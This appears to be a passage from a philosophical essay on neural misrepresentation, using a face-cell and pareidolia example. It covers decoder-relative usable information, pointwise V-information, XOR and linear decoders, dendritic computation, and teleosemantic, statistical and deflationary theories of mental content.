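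This is possible because the extra step performs a computation that the decoder could not. One threshold on the processed number is equivalent to two thresholds on the original rate, and we had excluded decoders with two thresholds. When V contains every function, the decoder could have performed the step itself, so the step adds no usable information. Xu and colleagues describe the increase as a violation of the data processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says it is not one, because the step creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and still holds for it.

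Baker and colleagues use this idea to explain why the brain has so many stages of visual processing, even though none of them can add Shannon information about the scene. The idea also implies that, relative to the same linear decoder, the first stage misrepresents the socket as a face and the next stage represents it correctly, without any new evidence about the socket.

### A measure for a single state

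Usable information is an average, so it doesn't identify which states are wrong. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for single cases, pointwise V-information:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the family's best decoder without access to the state, and g′ is its best decoder with access. The usable information is the average of the pointwise values over all cases. A negative pointwise value means the decoder gave the truth a lower probability with the state than without it.

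These are the values for the three states of the neuron:

| Object | Firing rate | Probability that a face is present, according to the decoder | Pointwise value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain object | 20 | 0.10 | +0.71 bits |
| Face | 40 | 0.78 | +0.79 bits |
| Socket | 60 | 0.99 | −5.98 bits |

The decoder assigns a higher probability to a face being present when it receives the socket's state than when it receives a real face's. This probability can only rise with the firing rate or only fall with it, and rising gives the better fit. As a result, one group of states has a large negative value, and it is the group we would want to call misrepresentations.

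A negative pointwise value could naturally serve as a measure of format-relative misrepresentation in a single case, but this use seems to be new. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the measure to identify which items in a data set are difficult for a language model. Baker and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues only for the point that processing can add usable information, and don't connect the measure to their own account of misrepresentation. The nearest precedent is in ordinary information theory, where *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) interprets negative values of pointwise mutual information as "misinformative".

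The formula gives pointwise mutual information when V contains every function, and comparing this with the value for a limited decoder helps to separate two kinds of error. For the socket, the pointwise mutual information is +0.86 bits, because a rate of 60 occurs only for sockets and so rules out a face. The negative value of −5.98 bits therefore comes entirely from the limits of the decoder. This error is a failure of format, unlike the one that would occur if the socket produced a rate of 40, as faces do. Both values would then be negative, and no decoder could have done better.

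There are three reasons not to treat the sign of the value as a definition of error. The first is that the value can be negative when the answer is right. Suppose the decoder gives the truth a probability of 0.9 without the state and 0.7 with it. The value is −0.36 bits, but the truth is still the likelier answer. An answer can also be wrong when the value isn't negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on three collections of sentences and found that its classifications started to go wrong at values of around +0.5 bits. In the version of our example with 10 faces and 90 sockets, the decoder gives every face about a 5% chance of being a face, as it would without the state. The values for the faces are therefore about zero, but a decoder that had to choose an answer would get every face wrong.

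Another reason is that the value depends on the other cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that the remark "That was great!" would have a different value in a collection of restaurant reviews than in one of film reviews. Similarly, the value of a neural response to a socket depends on how many sockets and faces the experimenters include. An experimenter could try to match the mixture to the person's everyday surroundings, but someone has to decide which surroundings count.

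Finally, the label may be at fault. Ethayarajh and colleagues report one of their lowest values, −3.5 bits, for the sentence "Cynthia chewed", which the data set labels ungrammatical. They found that some of the most difficult items were mislabelled. In neuroscience the equivalent problem is the choice of feature. If we label the objects by whether they look like faces, the value for the socket changes from −5.98 bits to +1 bit.

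### Exclusive-or

In the one-neuron example, different ways of fitting the decoder agree that the socket is the problem, but they don't always agree. Suppose two neurons are each either silent (0) or firing (1), and all four combinations are equally likely. The feature is present when exactly one neuron fires, a relation called exclusive-or (XOR).

The pair of neurons determines whether the feature is present, so the Shannon information is 1 bit. But no linear decoder can always give the right answer. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold θ, with the decoder answering "present" when the weighted sum exceeds θ. The decoder needs a > θ and b > θ to be right when only one neuron fires, so a + b > 2θ. It needs θ ≥ 0 to be right when both are silent, so 2θ ≥ θ. Therefore a + b > θ, and the decoder wrongly answers "present" when both neurons fire.

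A linear decoder's output depends on how we penalise its mistakes. Suppose we use a linear-logistic decoder and log loss, as in the definition of usable information, with both weights initially at zero and a probability of ½ for every pattern. Increasing the first neuron's weight would raise the probability for the two patterns in which it fires. The feature is present in one and absent in the other, so at first the gain and the loss cancel out. The same is true of increasing the second neuron's weight, and of raising the probability for all four patterns at once. Because log loss is a convex function of the weights, a point at which no small change helps is the best point overall. The best decoder therefore assigns a probability of ½ to every pattern. The usable information is 0 bits and the pointwise value of each pattern is 0, so by this measure none of the four states misrepresents anything.

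Now suppose we use a linear threshold decoder and count wrong answers. The best possible score is three out of four, and there are exactly four ways to achieve it:

| Decoder answers "present" when | Pattern it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| at least one neuron fires | both firing |
| at most one neuron fires | both silent |
| only the first neuron fires | only the second firing |
| only the second neuron fires | only the first firing |

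Each state is misrepresented according to one of these decoders and correctly represented according to the other three. Nothing in the neurons' activity favours one decoder over another. So whether a given state is misrepresented depends on the choice of loss function and then on an arbitrary choice among the decoders that do equally well under it.

A third method, the Fisher linear discriminant, doesn't break the tie. It is one of several ways of fitting a linear decoder that Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe, and it takes its weights from the difference between the average patterns of the two classes. In this example, each neuron fires in half the cases where the feature is present and half the cases where it is absent, so the averages are the same and the weights are all zero.

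A defender of the account can reply that equally likely patterns are a special case. If both neurons fire together only 10% of the time, and each of the other patterns occurs 30% of the time, then the first decoder in the table is right in 90% of cases and its rivals in 70%. The only misrepresentation is then the state with both neurons firing, which is also the rarest, as the phrase "edge-case instance" suggests. This reply is fair, but it makes the verdict depend on frequencies. The tie between decoders when patterns are equally likely shows that a family of decoders doesn't always contain a single best one, so "linear" may be too vague. To say which state is wrong, the account needs a particular decoder with specified weights.

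Processing would remove all the errors. If a third neuron fires only when the other two both fire, a linear decoder can add the first two and subtract twice the third. The result is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

### Is a linear decoder too strict?

One objection to linear decoders is that real neurons are more powerful. A neuron receives most of its input on branching fibres called dendrites, which can combine inputs nonlinearly. *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* (Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin, 2013) states that neurons whose dendrites produce spikes of their own resemble two-layer networks, which can compute XOR. Even neurons with only passive dendrites can compute some functions that no linear decoder can.

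The most direct evidence comes from human pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. Gidon and colleagues recorded from the cell body and a dendrite of these neurons and found dendritic spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to cause them and weaker when it was stronger. They built a detailed computer model in which these spikes allow a dendrite to respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, reports that in this model the cell's other dendrites respond only when two inputs arrive together, while the cell body fires in response to one or more inputs. A single neuron of this kind can do some of what a network with several layers can do.

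Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested whether an XOR computation could survive realistic conditions and affect the output of the whole cell. They simulated human pyramidal neurons with two groups of synapses. Either group alone made the neuron fire. When both were active, the dendrite stayed at such a high voltage that it could no longer produce spikes, and the neuron went silent. The result held for three cell shapes, and whether the synapses were clustered on one branch or spread over several. However, the synapses had to be active at irregular moments, and the XOR-like response collapsed when they were all active at once.

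These results come from models, so they don't show how often living brains compute XOR in single neurons, but they do undermine the assumption that one neuron can only do what a linear decoder does. A neuron that fires at moderate input and falls silent at high input could also decode our original example correctly, since it could respond to a rate of 40 and not to 20 or 60. Relative to that neuron, the socket's state is not a misrepresentation. Timing also matters, because the same neuron may be a suitable decoder for XOR when its inputs are spread out in time but not when they coincide.

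The usual defence of linear decoding, that it is a cautious test, works when researchers want to show that information is usable but not when they want to show misrepresentation. If a linear decoder can extract a feature, a more powerful one can too, so a positive result is safe as far as computing power goes. But the evidence for misrepresentation consists of the decoder's failures. A decoder weaker than the brain's own will fail on states that the brain handles correctly, so a more cautious test produces more false findings of misrepresentation.

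A better reply is to change the family of decoders, since the definition of usable information does not require V to be linear. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen suggest, for example, that a neuron might respond according to how close the current pattern is to a preferred one. With one neuron, this amounts to two thresholds, which would remove the errors about sockets.

### Is it too lax?

The opposite objection is that a linear decoder can use information that no neuron could collect. The decoder usually has access to every recorded neuron, whereas, as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out, no single neuron is likely to receive input from all of the primary visual cortex. They imagine an intruder who enters the laboratory at night and mathematically rotates the recorded data, mixing every neuron's responses with those of all the others. The individual neurons would then look nothing like neurons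 in the visual cortex, but the linear decoding results would be the same. Harvey and colleagues state that rotation doesn't affect a linear decoder's accuracy if the penalty depends only on the overall size of its weights. The rotation could make a great difference to a neuron connected to just a few of the cells.

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, conclude that unconstrained linear decoders may be both "overly limiting" and "overly greedy". One of their examples of greed comes from fMRI, which divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. A linear decoder can decode the orientation of lines from voxels in the primary visual cortex, but it may rely on large-scale biases in how the area maps the visual field rather than on the activity of the cells that respond to orientation. No neuron downstream could use the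 signal in that form. Ivanova and colleagues also note that when a decoder uses recordings from the whole brain, as it often does with MEG, no brain region could receive all of its inputs, so only the observer reads the information. The same caution applies to the MEG results of Wardle and colleagues, which show that the signals for real and illusory faces differ, but not that any part of the brain could use the difference.

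A decoder that uses more information than the brain's own readout can miss misrepresentations. Suppose a downstream region receives input from only a few of the neurons that respond to the socket, and those few respond as they would to a face. A linear decoder with access to the whole population may still classify the response as "no face", in which case the decoder standard counts no misrepresentation. The same decoder may be too weak in other respects, so it can also make errors on states that the brain reads correctly.

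Researchers can restrict how much information a decoder extracts by limiting its connections to neurons. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe increasingly strict limits, from a weighted sum of all the neurons to a sum of a small number, a sum of neighbouring ones, and finally a single neuron. Applying these limits requires recordings of individual cells. Ivanova and colleagues warn that this may be impossible with most human data, because one voxel or electrode combines the signals of many neurons.

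Some evidence suggests that sparse connections reduce decoding performance less than one might expect. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compares small groups of neurons from the retina and visual cortex on several decoding-based measures. The scores came close to their maximum with about 5% of the neurons, provided the researchers selected neurons for the information they carried. A real downstream neuron may not have such well-chosen inputs. The scores were also similarly high whether the selected neurons were spread across the full range of response types or concentrated in a few clusters, so the scores are a poor guide to how a population encodes information. Two decoders with nearly the same overall score can also fail on different stimuli, as the four XOR decoders do, and misrepresentation depends on these individual failures rather than the overall score.

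Ivanova and colleagues propose that researchers measure the complexity of decoders instead of dividing them into linear and nonlinear ones. They discuss three measures: the number of adjustable parameters, the length of the shortest description of the decoder, and the number of examples it needs to learn. Simpler decoders would then be more likely candidates for what the brain does, with no sharp cutoff. Applied to misrepresentation, this would mean asking how complex a decoder must be to read a state correctly, instead of whether the state is wrong. For the socket in our example, the decoder needs at least two thresholds. Experiments on what the brain itself reads out would have to show whether its own decoder is that complex.

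## Accounts that keep the true state of the world as the standard

Several other theories also stop "face" from widening into "face or socket", but they fix a state's content without using tasks or decoders. On these theories, a state misrepresents only if its content is false of the world, however well or badly things go for the state's owner.

### Biological functions

The best-known group of such theories is teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its biological function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. An organ can fail to perform its function, so functions leave room for error.

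The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1986 essay *Misrepresentation* starts from the sense of "means" in which smoke means fire. In this sense, a doorbell's ring cannot misrepresent, because it means that someone has pushed the button only if someone has. But when a short circuit sets off the bell, we still take the ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. Dretske calls this functional meaning (Feser 2010). The bell gets its function from us, but Dretske suggests that parts of an organism can get theirs from the organism's biological needs.

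Dretske's example is a marine bacterium with magnetosomes, tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere they pull the bacterium towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. If someone reverses the field with a bar magnet, the bacterium swims up. If the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where the safe water is, they now misrepresent its direction. In later work Dretske also derived functions from learning. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary of this version, an internal state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some condition F. It thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so represents F. The state is false whenever it occurs without F.

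Ruth Millikan's theory instead bases a state's content on its consumer, the process that uses the state. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Listeners run up trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. A call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. Running up a tree is the right response to a leopard, so the leopard call is about leopards and is false if there is no leopard, whatever caused the call. Lecture notes titled *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* apply the theory to the bacterium. Its magnetosomes represent the direction away from oxygen, not north, because only oxygen affects whether swimming that way is useful.

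Karen Neander bases a sensory state's content on the process that produces the state. She holds that the state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing it, so the state is false when something else triggers it. Neander and Millikan disagree about what visual states represent in a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, but they agree that a state is false if its content doesn't match the world.

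Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* starts from what Shea calls task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system achieves across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning, or by its contribution to the organism's survival. In the simplest cases, a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains how the system achieves the outcome. The representation is false if the condition doesn't hold.

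Suppose that the FFA evolved to help people find each other, and that its activity helps with this by correlating with faces. On Shea's theory, the activity then represents faces, and it misrepresents a socket when it responds to one. This function plays the same role as the task "identify other humans" in Baker and colleagues' argument. But on the usefulness-relative account, the task is researchers' hypothesis about what the state is useful for, whereas a teleosemantic function is a fact about the organism's past, which researchers can get wrong. That past may not pick out a single function.

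Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, objects that teleosemantics treats every misrepresentation as a malfunction, although brains are noisy and make mistakes when working normally. This is not a good objection to Papineau's version of the theory. If a healthy vervet takes a dappled log for a leopard, its call is false because there is no leopard, and no part of the monkey has to be malfunctioning. Pareidolia, which was a difficulty for Hacohen's account because it occurs in healthy people, is likewise a misrepresentation without a malfunction.

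Usher's objections to relying on history are more serious. If content depends on evolutionary history, a creature that formed by chance in a swamp, with a brain exactly like ours, would have states with no content, and so they could not be wrong. Usher also cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to tell cats from dogs. Usher reports that some neurons responded to cats, but responded to long-legged animals instead after the task changed to one that cut across the two species. The neurons' history seems to imply that they still represent cats. A defender can say that the new training gave the neurons a new function, which Dretske's later version and Shea's theory allow. Usher replies that the neurons' present performance then decides their content, which makes the history unnecessary.

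### Error from statistics alone

Usher's own theory does without functions. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, rather than whatever caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state the theory as two conditions. An internal state Rᵢ represents a kind of thing Sᵢ if, for every other kind Sⱼ and every other state Rⱼ:

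1. P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ)
2. P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ)

Condition 1 requires that no other kind of thing be as likely to produce the state. Condition 2 requires that no other state make the presence of Sᵢ as probable. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a state DOG, which dogs trigger most reliably, though wolves or fat cats sometimes trigger it. A second state, MAMMAL, also responds to dogs, but Condition 2 prevents it from representing them because a dog is more probable given DOG than given MAMMAL. When a fat cat triggers DOG, the state still represents a dog, so the representation is false.

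The phrase "most likely to have caused it" is misleading, because condition 1 compares how probable the state is given each cause, not how probable each cause is given the state. *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000), which defends a closely related theory, discusses a bird that raises many false alarms about cats. For illustration, suppose that a cat is nearby on 100 of 10,000 occasions, and that the bird's alarm state occurs on 99 of these and on 5,940 of the other 9,900. The alarm is then false 98% of the time it occurs, and its most likely cause is something other than a cat. But the state still represents cats, because a cat triggers it with probability 0.99 and other things trigger it with probability 0.60. A purely statistical theory can therefore allow a state to be wrong most of the time.

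The theory can also rule out some disjunctive contents. The earlier example had 90 faces, 10 sockets and 100 plain objects. If only 8 of the sockets put the FFA in state F, the probability of F is 1 given a face, 0.80 given a socket, and 0.98 given "face or socket", so "face" beats the disjunction under condition 1. Yet the state carries 0.93 bits of information about whether a face or socket is present, and only 0.79 bits about whether a face is present. The results differ because Usher compares log P(R | S)/P(R), the pointwise value for one state and one kind of thing, rather than mutual information in the usual sense, which is averaged over all cases.

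The same comparison can make the content too narrow. Suppose faces seen from the front always produce F, but faces in profile sometimes don't. Then "face seen from the front" beats "face" as the content of F, and the theory counts a response to a profile as an error. To avoid this, the theory needs a list of the kinds that may compete. In a 2004 comment, Usher compares a kind with others "known by the network", so the list depends on what the system can already distinguish.

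In *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005), Eliasmith separates a state's referent (the thing it is about) from its content (the properties it ascribes to that thing). The referent is the set of causes on which the state depends most strongly under all stimulus conditions, excluding causes inside the nervous system. Eliasmith requires causes because a strong correlation can be accidental, such as the one between a clock in Ottawa striking twelve and someone in Montreal going to lunch. The content comes from the decoder that best recovers the input signal from neural activity over all inputs.

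This is how Eliasmith deals with a cat that triggers someone's "dog" state:

- Over all conditions, the state depends most strongly on dogs. Under the conditions of this occasion, it depends most strongly on the cat. The mismatch is the error.
- The state doesn't represent "dog or this cat", because over all conditions this cat has a stronger connection to the person's "cat" state.
- It doesn't represent "dog or this cat in this light" either, because nobody can test a trigger under all conditions if its description already specifies the conditions.

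The argument requires the person to have a separate "cat" state. Eliasmith accepts that someone who can't tell cats from dogs does not misrepresent a cat by their own, "personal" standard. They misrepresent it only by a social standard, set by how other people categorise the animal, or by an absolute one, set by how possible observers with better knowledge would categorise it. In pareidolia, most adults can also represent sockets as sockets, so their "face" state can count as wrong under the theory. An infant without such a representation might make no personal error.

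Eliasmith also prefers to treat error as a matter of degree. If someone remembers a dog as black, we can show them shades of black closer and closer to the dog's until they choose the wrong one. It would be odd to conclude that they misrepresented the dog all along. Neurons have limited precision, so every representation is inaccurate at some level of detail. Calling a representation simply wrong requires a threshold, and Eliasmith thinks the choice of threshold needs an argument.

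Artiga and Sebastián object that frequent error remains impossible in some cases. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose 40% of these insects are bees, and each bee and each dronefly puts a predator in an avoidance state with probability 0.6. We would like to say that the state represents bees and is false 60% of the time. But bees are no more likely than droneflies to trigger the state, so condition 1 fails and the state doesn't represent bees. Artiga and Sebastián add that content shouldn't depend on how common bees are, but their example doesn't show that it does, because killing some bees would not change how often each remaining bee triggers the state. The example does show that a state cannot represent one thing if something else triggers it equally well.

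If droneflies triggered the state slightly more reliably than bees, one could accept that the state represents droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián answer that we then could not explain why a predator avoids harmless food. This is a good answer, but it depends on what the predator does with the state, and so introduces something like Millikan's consumer. One could also reply that the state represents bee-like things in general, rather than either insect. Artiga and Sebastián find this plausible at most for simple animals, since humans can certainly think about bees, even if most of the insects they take for bees are droneflies.

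### Is information enough after all?

Usher's theory allows misrepresentation without mentioning a task or a decoder. If it works in even some cases, error doesn't always require one of the standards that Baker and colleagues describe. But their claim about information concerns only Level 1, at which a state represents everything it carries information about. Usher gives up Level 1 by having a state represent only one of those things. Eliasmith gives it up too, and agrees with Dretske that there is no such thing as "misinformation" in the technical sense of information.

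Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a simpler theory, on which a belief has a proposition as its content exactly when the two are positively correlated. They point out that such a belief can be false, since a positive correlation need not be perfect. Without a further restriction, however, the theory still faces the disjunction problem, because the FFA's response is positively correlated with both "a face is present" and "a face or a socket is present".

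Statistics can sometimes give a reason to prefer "face", but not in Baker and colleagues' example. If every face and every socket produces F, condition 1 ends in a tie, as it did for the bees and droneflies, and something else, such as a task, has to break it.

### Targets and forced errors

The theories described so far try to find one content that a state keeps even when the wrong thing triggers it. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts instead with a theory of error. Suppose a chess program is evaluating a move and needs to represent the position after three further moves. It represents a slightly different position, which happens to be a stalemate. It therefore treats the moves as leading to stalemate and rejects the move it was evaluating.

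The representation accurately describes a stalemate, but the program mistakenly uses it for a position that isn't one. Cummins uses "target" for the position the program needed to represent and "content" for the position it did represent. Error is a mismatch between the two. The target depends on the function of that step in the computation and on where the pieces would be. For perception, Cummins gives the example of a visual system whose function is to represent the layout of the scene around the viewer. Its target at any moment is the actual layout at that moment.

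Whatever fixes a representation's content must be independent of whatever fixes its target, since otherwise the two could never differ. Cummins therefore rejects causal theories and teleosemantics, arguing that both identify a representation's content with its target in some privileged set of successful uses. In pareidolia, when a person sees a face in a socket, the target is the socket and the content is that a face is there. On Cummins's account, the function of the visual process fixes the target but not the content, whereas in teleosemantics it fixes the content.

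In the chapter *More about Error*, Cummins distinguishes forced errors from unforced ones. An error is forced if nothing in the system's scheme of representation represents the target correctly. For example, someone with only three colours cannot colour every map so that neighbouring countries always differ. A zoologist who mistakes a vole for a mouse makes an unforced error, because a correct representation was available.

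A limited decoder resembles a limited scheme, but Cummins warns against confusing what a scheme can represent with what a system can do with it. Galileo represented the distance a body travels by the area of a figure whose sides stood for time and velocity. If the acceleration varied, the figure had a curved edge. Its area still represented the distance, but nobody could yet use that information because the standard straightedge-and-compass geometry of the day could not compare such areas.

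The neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second for plain objects, 40 for faces and 60 for sockets is in the same position as Galileo's figure. The scheme is adequate because it has a separate rate for sockets. A decoder with one threshold has to make mistakes, but only because it cannot use the difference between 40 and 60, so these are not forced errors in Cummins's sense.

Now suppose that the neuron can fire only at 20 or 40, and fires at 40 for both faces and sockets. If its target is which of the three kinds of object is present, it has no correct rate for a socket, so the error is forced. If its target is only whether a face is present, it could have fired at 20, so the error is unforced. In either case, no decoder that receives only the firing rate can distinguish a socket from a face. The decoder's performance therefore doesn't show whether the error was forced, which depends on the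 neuron's target.

### Readout representation

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, put a decoder at the centre of their definition of content, but still judge errors by the state of the world. Let x be an input, such as a scene, and h the internal state it produces. A readout π turns h into a signal, such as a category. A separate function, which we can write as T, gives the true signal for x. Their definitions are then:

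- h represents s if π(h) = s.
- h misrepresents if π(h) ≠ T(x), provided that the system is capable of representing such signals at all.

The last condition requires the system to be right about at least two inputs with different true signals, which excludes a readout that gives the same answer to everything. The format-relative account needed some minimum success rate before we could speak of misrepresentation. This minimum is about as low as it could be, since a system that was right about one rope and one snake, and wrong about every other object, would meet it.

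In Onoo and colleagues' first example, a person sees a rope and reports a snake. The readout is the report, and the true signal is "rope". They argue that if a state represents what causes it, this state represents a rope and we can't say what went wrong. By their definition, the state represents a snake, and it misrepresents because the object is a rope. If the same person looks again in a different state of mind and reports "rope", the new internal state is correct.

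Dreams are harder to classify. A sleeping person dreams of a dog, and a readout that worked while the person was awake gives "dog". Onoo and colleagues set the true signal to "no stimulus", but say that the dream is not a misrepresentation "in the strict sense". Their formal definition seems to imply that it is, since "dog" differs from "no stimulus". They could avoid this by saying that a dream has no true signal to compare the readout with. That restriction seems sensible, but the definition would have to include it.

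Their experiments test how many different internal states can represent the same input. They added random noise to the internal states of artificial networks, then used a readout called feature inversion, which searches for the image whose own internal state is closest to the noisy one. They measured differences as 1 minus the correlation coefficient, so 0 means a perfect correlation. In the lower and middle layers of the image network VGG19, they could recover images to within 0.1 of the originals even after moving the internal states by 0.7.

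By their definition, a state can be far from the one an image normally produces and still represent that image correctly. But this result depends on the readout. Feature inversion uses the network itself to search for a matching image, so it is much more powerful than a linear decoder, and a weaker readout might assign different content to the same noisy state.

### Fixing content and fixing correctness

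Onoo and colleagues use the readout to determine what the state is about and the true signal to determine whether it is correct. A task can have the same limited role as the readout. "Identify other humans" may be a reason to take the FFA's activity to be about faces, while the presence or absence of a face determines whether that activity is correct. Alternatively, success at the task could itself be the standard of correctness, in which case the state would be wrong whenever the task failed.

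The two standards often agree, but not always. Imagine rescuers searching a dark building for people:

| What happens | If the task only fixes the content as "face" | If success at the task is the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A rescuer sees a face in a socket and finds nobody | Error | Error |
| A rescuer sees a real face and finds the person | Correct | Correct |
| A rescuer sees a real face but loses the person in the smoke | Correct | Error |
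| A rescuer sees a face in a socket, walks over, and finds someone lying below it | Error | Correct |

The last two rows show that if success is the standard, smoke or luck can change whether the rescuer's visual state counts as correct. This is a strange way to evaluate what the rescuer saw, though it may be acceptable for evaluating the whole rescue.

Baker and colleagues illustrate each of their two accounts of misrepresentation in a panel of one figure, and in both panels, whether a response is an error depends on the state of the world. In the panel about tasks, they describe the mistake as the misrepresentation of face-like objects as faces, so it depends on what the object is. Their example is a response characteristic of faces when no face is present. This doesn't require the stronger standard, although their statement in the text that such responses "fail to serve that task" could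 suggest it.

In the panel about format, each pattern is labeled by whether a face or a face-like object produced it, and some patterns fall on the wrong side of the decoder's line. Without the labels, the line would still divide the patterns into two groups, but no pattern would be on the wrong side.

Both accounts are therefore closer to teleosemantics and readout representation than they first appear. They make the content of a state depend on a task or a decoder, but can keep truth as the standard once that content is fixed. Of the accounts described so far, Pesonen's comes closest to replacing that standard, because it identifies errors by comparing a person's expectations with later observations.

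## Accounts on which misrepresentation is part of the scientist's description

Teleosemantics and Usher's statistical theory differ on which facts about the organism and its surroundings fix the content of a brain state. Other philosophers think that these facts never fully determine the content, and that scientists settle it when they choose how to describe the state. On this view, the neurons, their firing and the causes of that firing are as real as anything else in biology, but the claim that the activity is about faces is partly the scientist's contribution, and so is the verdict that it misrepresents a socket.

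### Theory and gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan, whose book *Deflating Mental Representation* appeared in 2025, is the main champion of this view. She summarises it in three claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. Describing a brain state as a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. And people always attribute content to a state for some practical purpose.

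Egan's simplest example is a device that adds. Its physical states cause one another, and we can match them with numbers so that the states matched with 2 and 3 cause the state matched with 5. The states and their causal order are facts about the device, but the matching is an interpretation of it. Egan is likewise a realist about the brain states that act as causes, but not about their content.

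Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, separates the "theory proper" of a mental capacity from a "gloss" on it. The theory proper consists of

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, such as the smoothing function in early vision that takes light intensities across an image and gives their rate of change;
- the algorithms, structures and processes that compute it;
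- an "ecological component", which is typically a set of facts about how internal states covary with things in the organism's normal environment.

If the smoothing mechanism's output normally covaries with the edges of objects, these three parts are enough to explain how the mechanism helps someone see edges. Saying that the output "represents an edge" adds a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability being explained. A gloss also helps researchers keep track of what a complicated system is doing, and it can stand in for parts of a theory that nobody has worked out yet.

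Misrepresentation comes in with the gloss. Once we describe a state as representing an edge, we can divide its occurrences into accurate ones, with the normal cause, and mistakes. The choice of gloss can change which occurrences are mistakes. Flies, frog food and small dark moving things all correlate with the state that makes a frog snap, and Egan thinks that what the theorist wants to explain decides between them. Suppose a frog snaps at a moving plastic pellet:

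| What the theorist wants to explain | Content of the frog's state | Verdict on the pellet |
|---|---|---|
| The frog's role in its environmental niche | Fly | Error |
| How the process contributes to the frog's survival | Frog food | Error |
| How the prey-catching mechanism works | Small dark moving thing | Correct |

The choice of interpretation is still constrained. Egan says that we could interpret a system as representing stock prices only if its states tracked the market, which, barring a miracle, would require a causal connection with it. There is also still failure without content, since the theory proper is supposed to explain a system's occasional failures as well as its successes. The pellet has no nutritional value under any description, but whether the frog's internal state was false depends on the gloss.

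A reader of Egan's summary objected that researchers already describe an ability in terms of success and error before they theorize about it, so this description is not an optional addition to the theory. Egan agrees that researchers begin with such descriptions but denies that the explanation must use the same terms. Biochemistry, for example, explains life without mentioning a life force, and a successful explanation of representation may likewise seem to leave out what it explains.

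Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, make a related objection about method. Experimenters find the relevant brain signals by looking for activity that correlates with something, such as a feature of the stimulus, which they provisionally take the activity to represent. Later results may lead them to revise both the content and the signal, for instance from the firing of single cells to the pattern across a population. Mace and Roskies think that if content guides the search for the states Egan is a realist about, it belongs in the theory. Egan responds, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, that the correlated feature helps to determine content but is not itself content. Egan also argues, it seems correctly, that a provisional description can lead to a discovery without being part of the finished theory.

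Other critics accept that there are several candidates for a state's content but deny that the choice between them has to depend on our interests. Shea bases content on correlations that figure in causal explanations, and argues that content is therefore no more interest-relative than the properties found in other sciences. Egan objects that too many objective relations could play this role, and that Shea's way of choosing among them depends on the theorist's interests. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, points out that being unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer is up to us. Orlandi compares such states to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on context.

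Orlandi's comparison is useful for thinking about error. When a storm lowers the air pressure, the instrument shows too great a height in an aircraft but the correct pressure in a weather station. Whether it is wrong depends on how people use it, and that use is a fact about the instrument's situation, not about the interests of someone studying it. But somebody installed the altimeter to measure height, whereas nobody installed the FFA, so the comparison supports realism about the brain only if something in the organism can play the installer's role.

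### Errors as deviations from a model

Critics have also told Egan that if content is only a gloss, the brain has no representations, and if it is more than a gloss, her view is just realism. Andrew Richmond, a co-author of *Use and usability*, avoids this dilemma by declining to say what a representation is. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, he asks instead what talking about representations lets scientists do, and answers that it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another.

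If you found an unfamiliar computer, you would probably treat its electrical states as 1s and 0s and look for circuits that compute logical functions. Logic would then be your model of the wiring. Researchers have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, in the same way. They describe one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion, because the moon's motion is a good model of how the part moves.

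In neuroscience, the model comes from the environment. In the world, an object's simple visual features are related to whether it is a face. If the brain goes from registering those features to a state that reliably accompanies faces, that relation is a rough model of what the brain does. Describing the FFA as representing faces is a way of applying this model.

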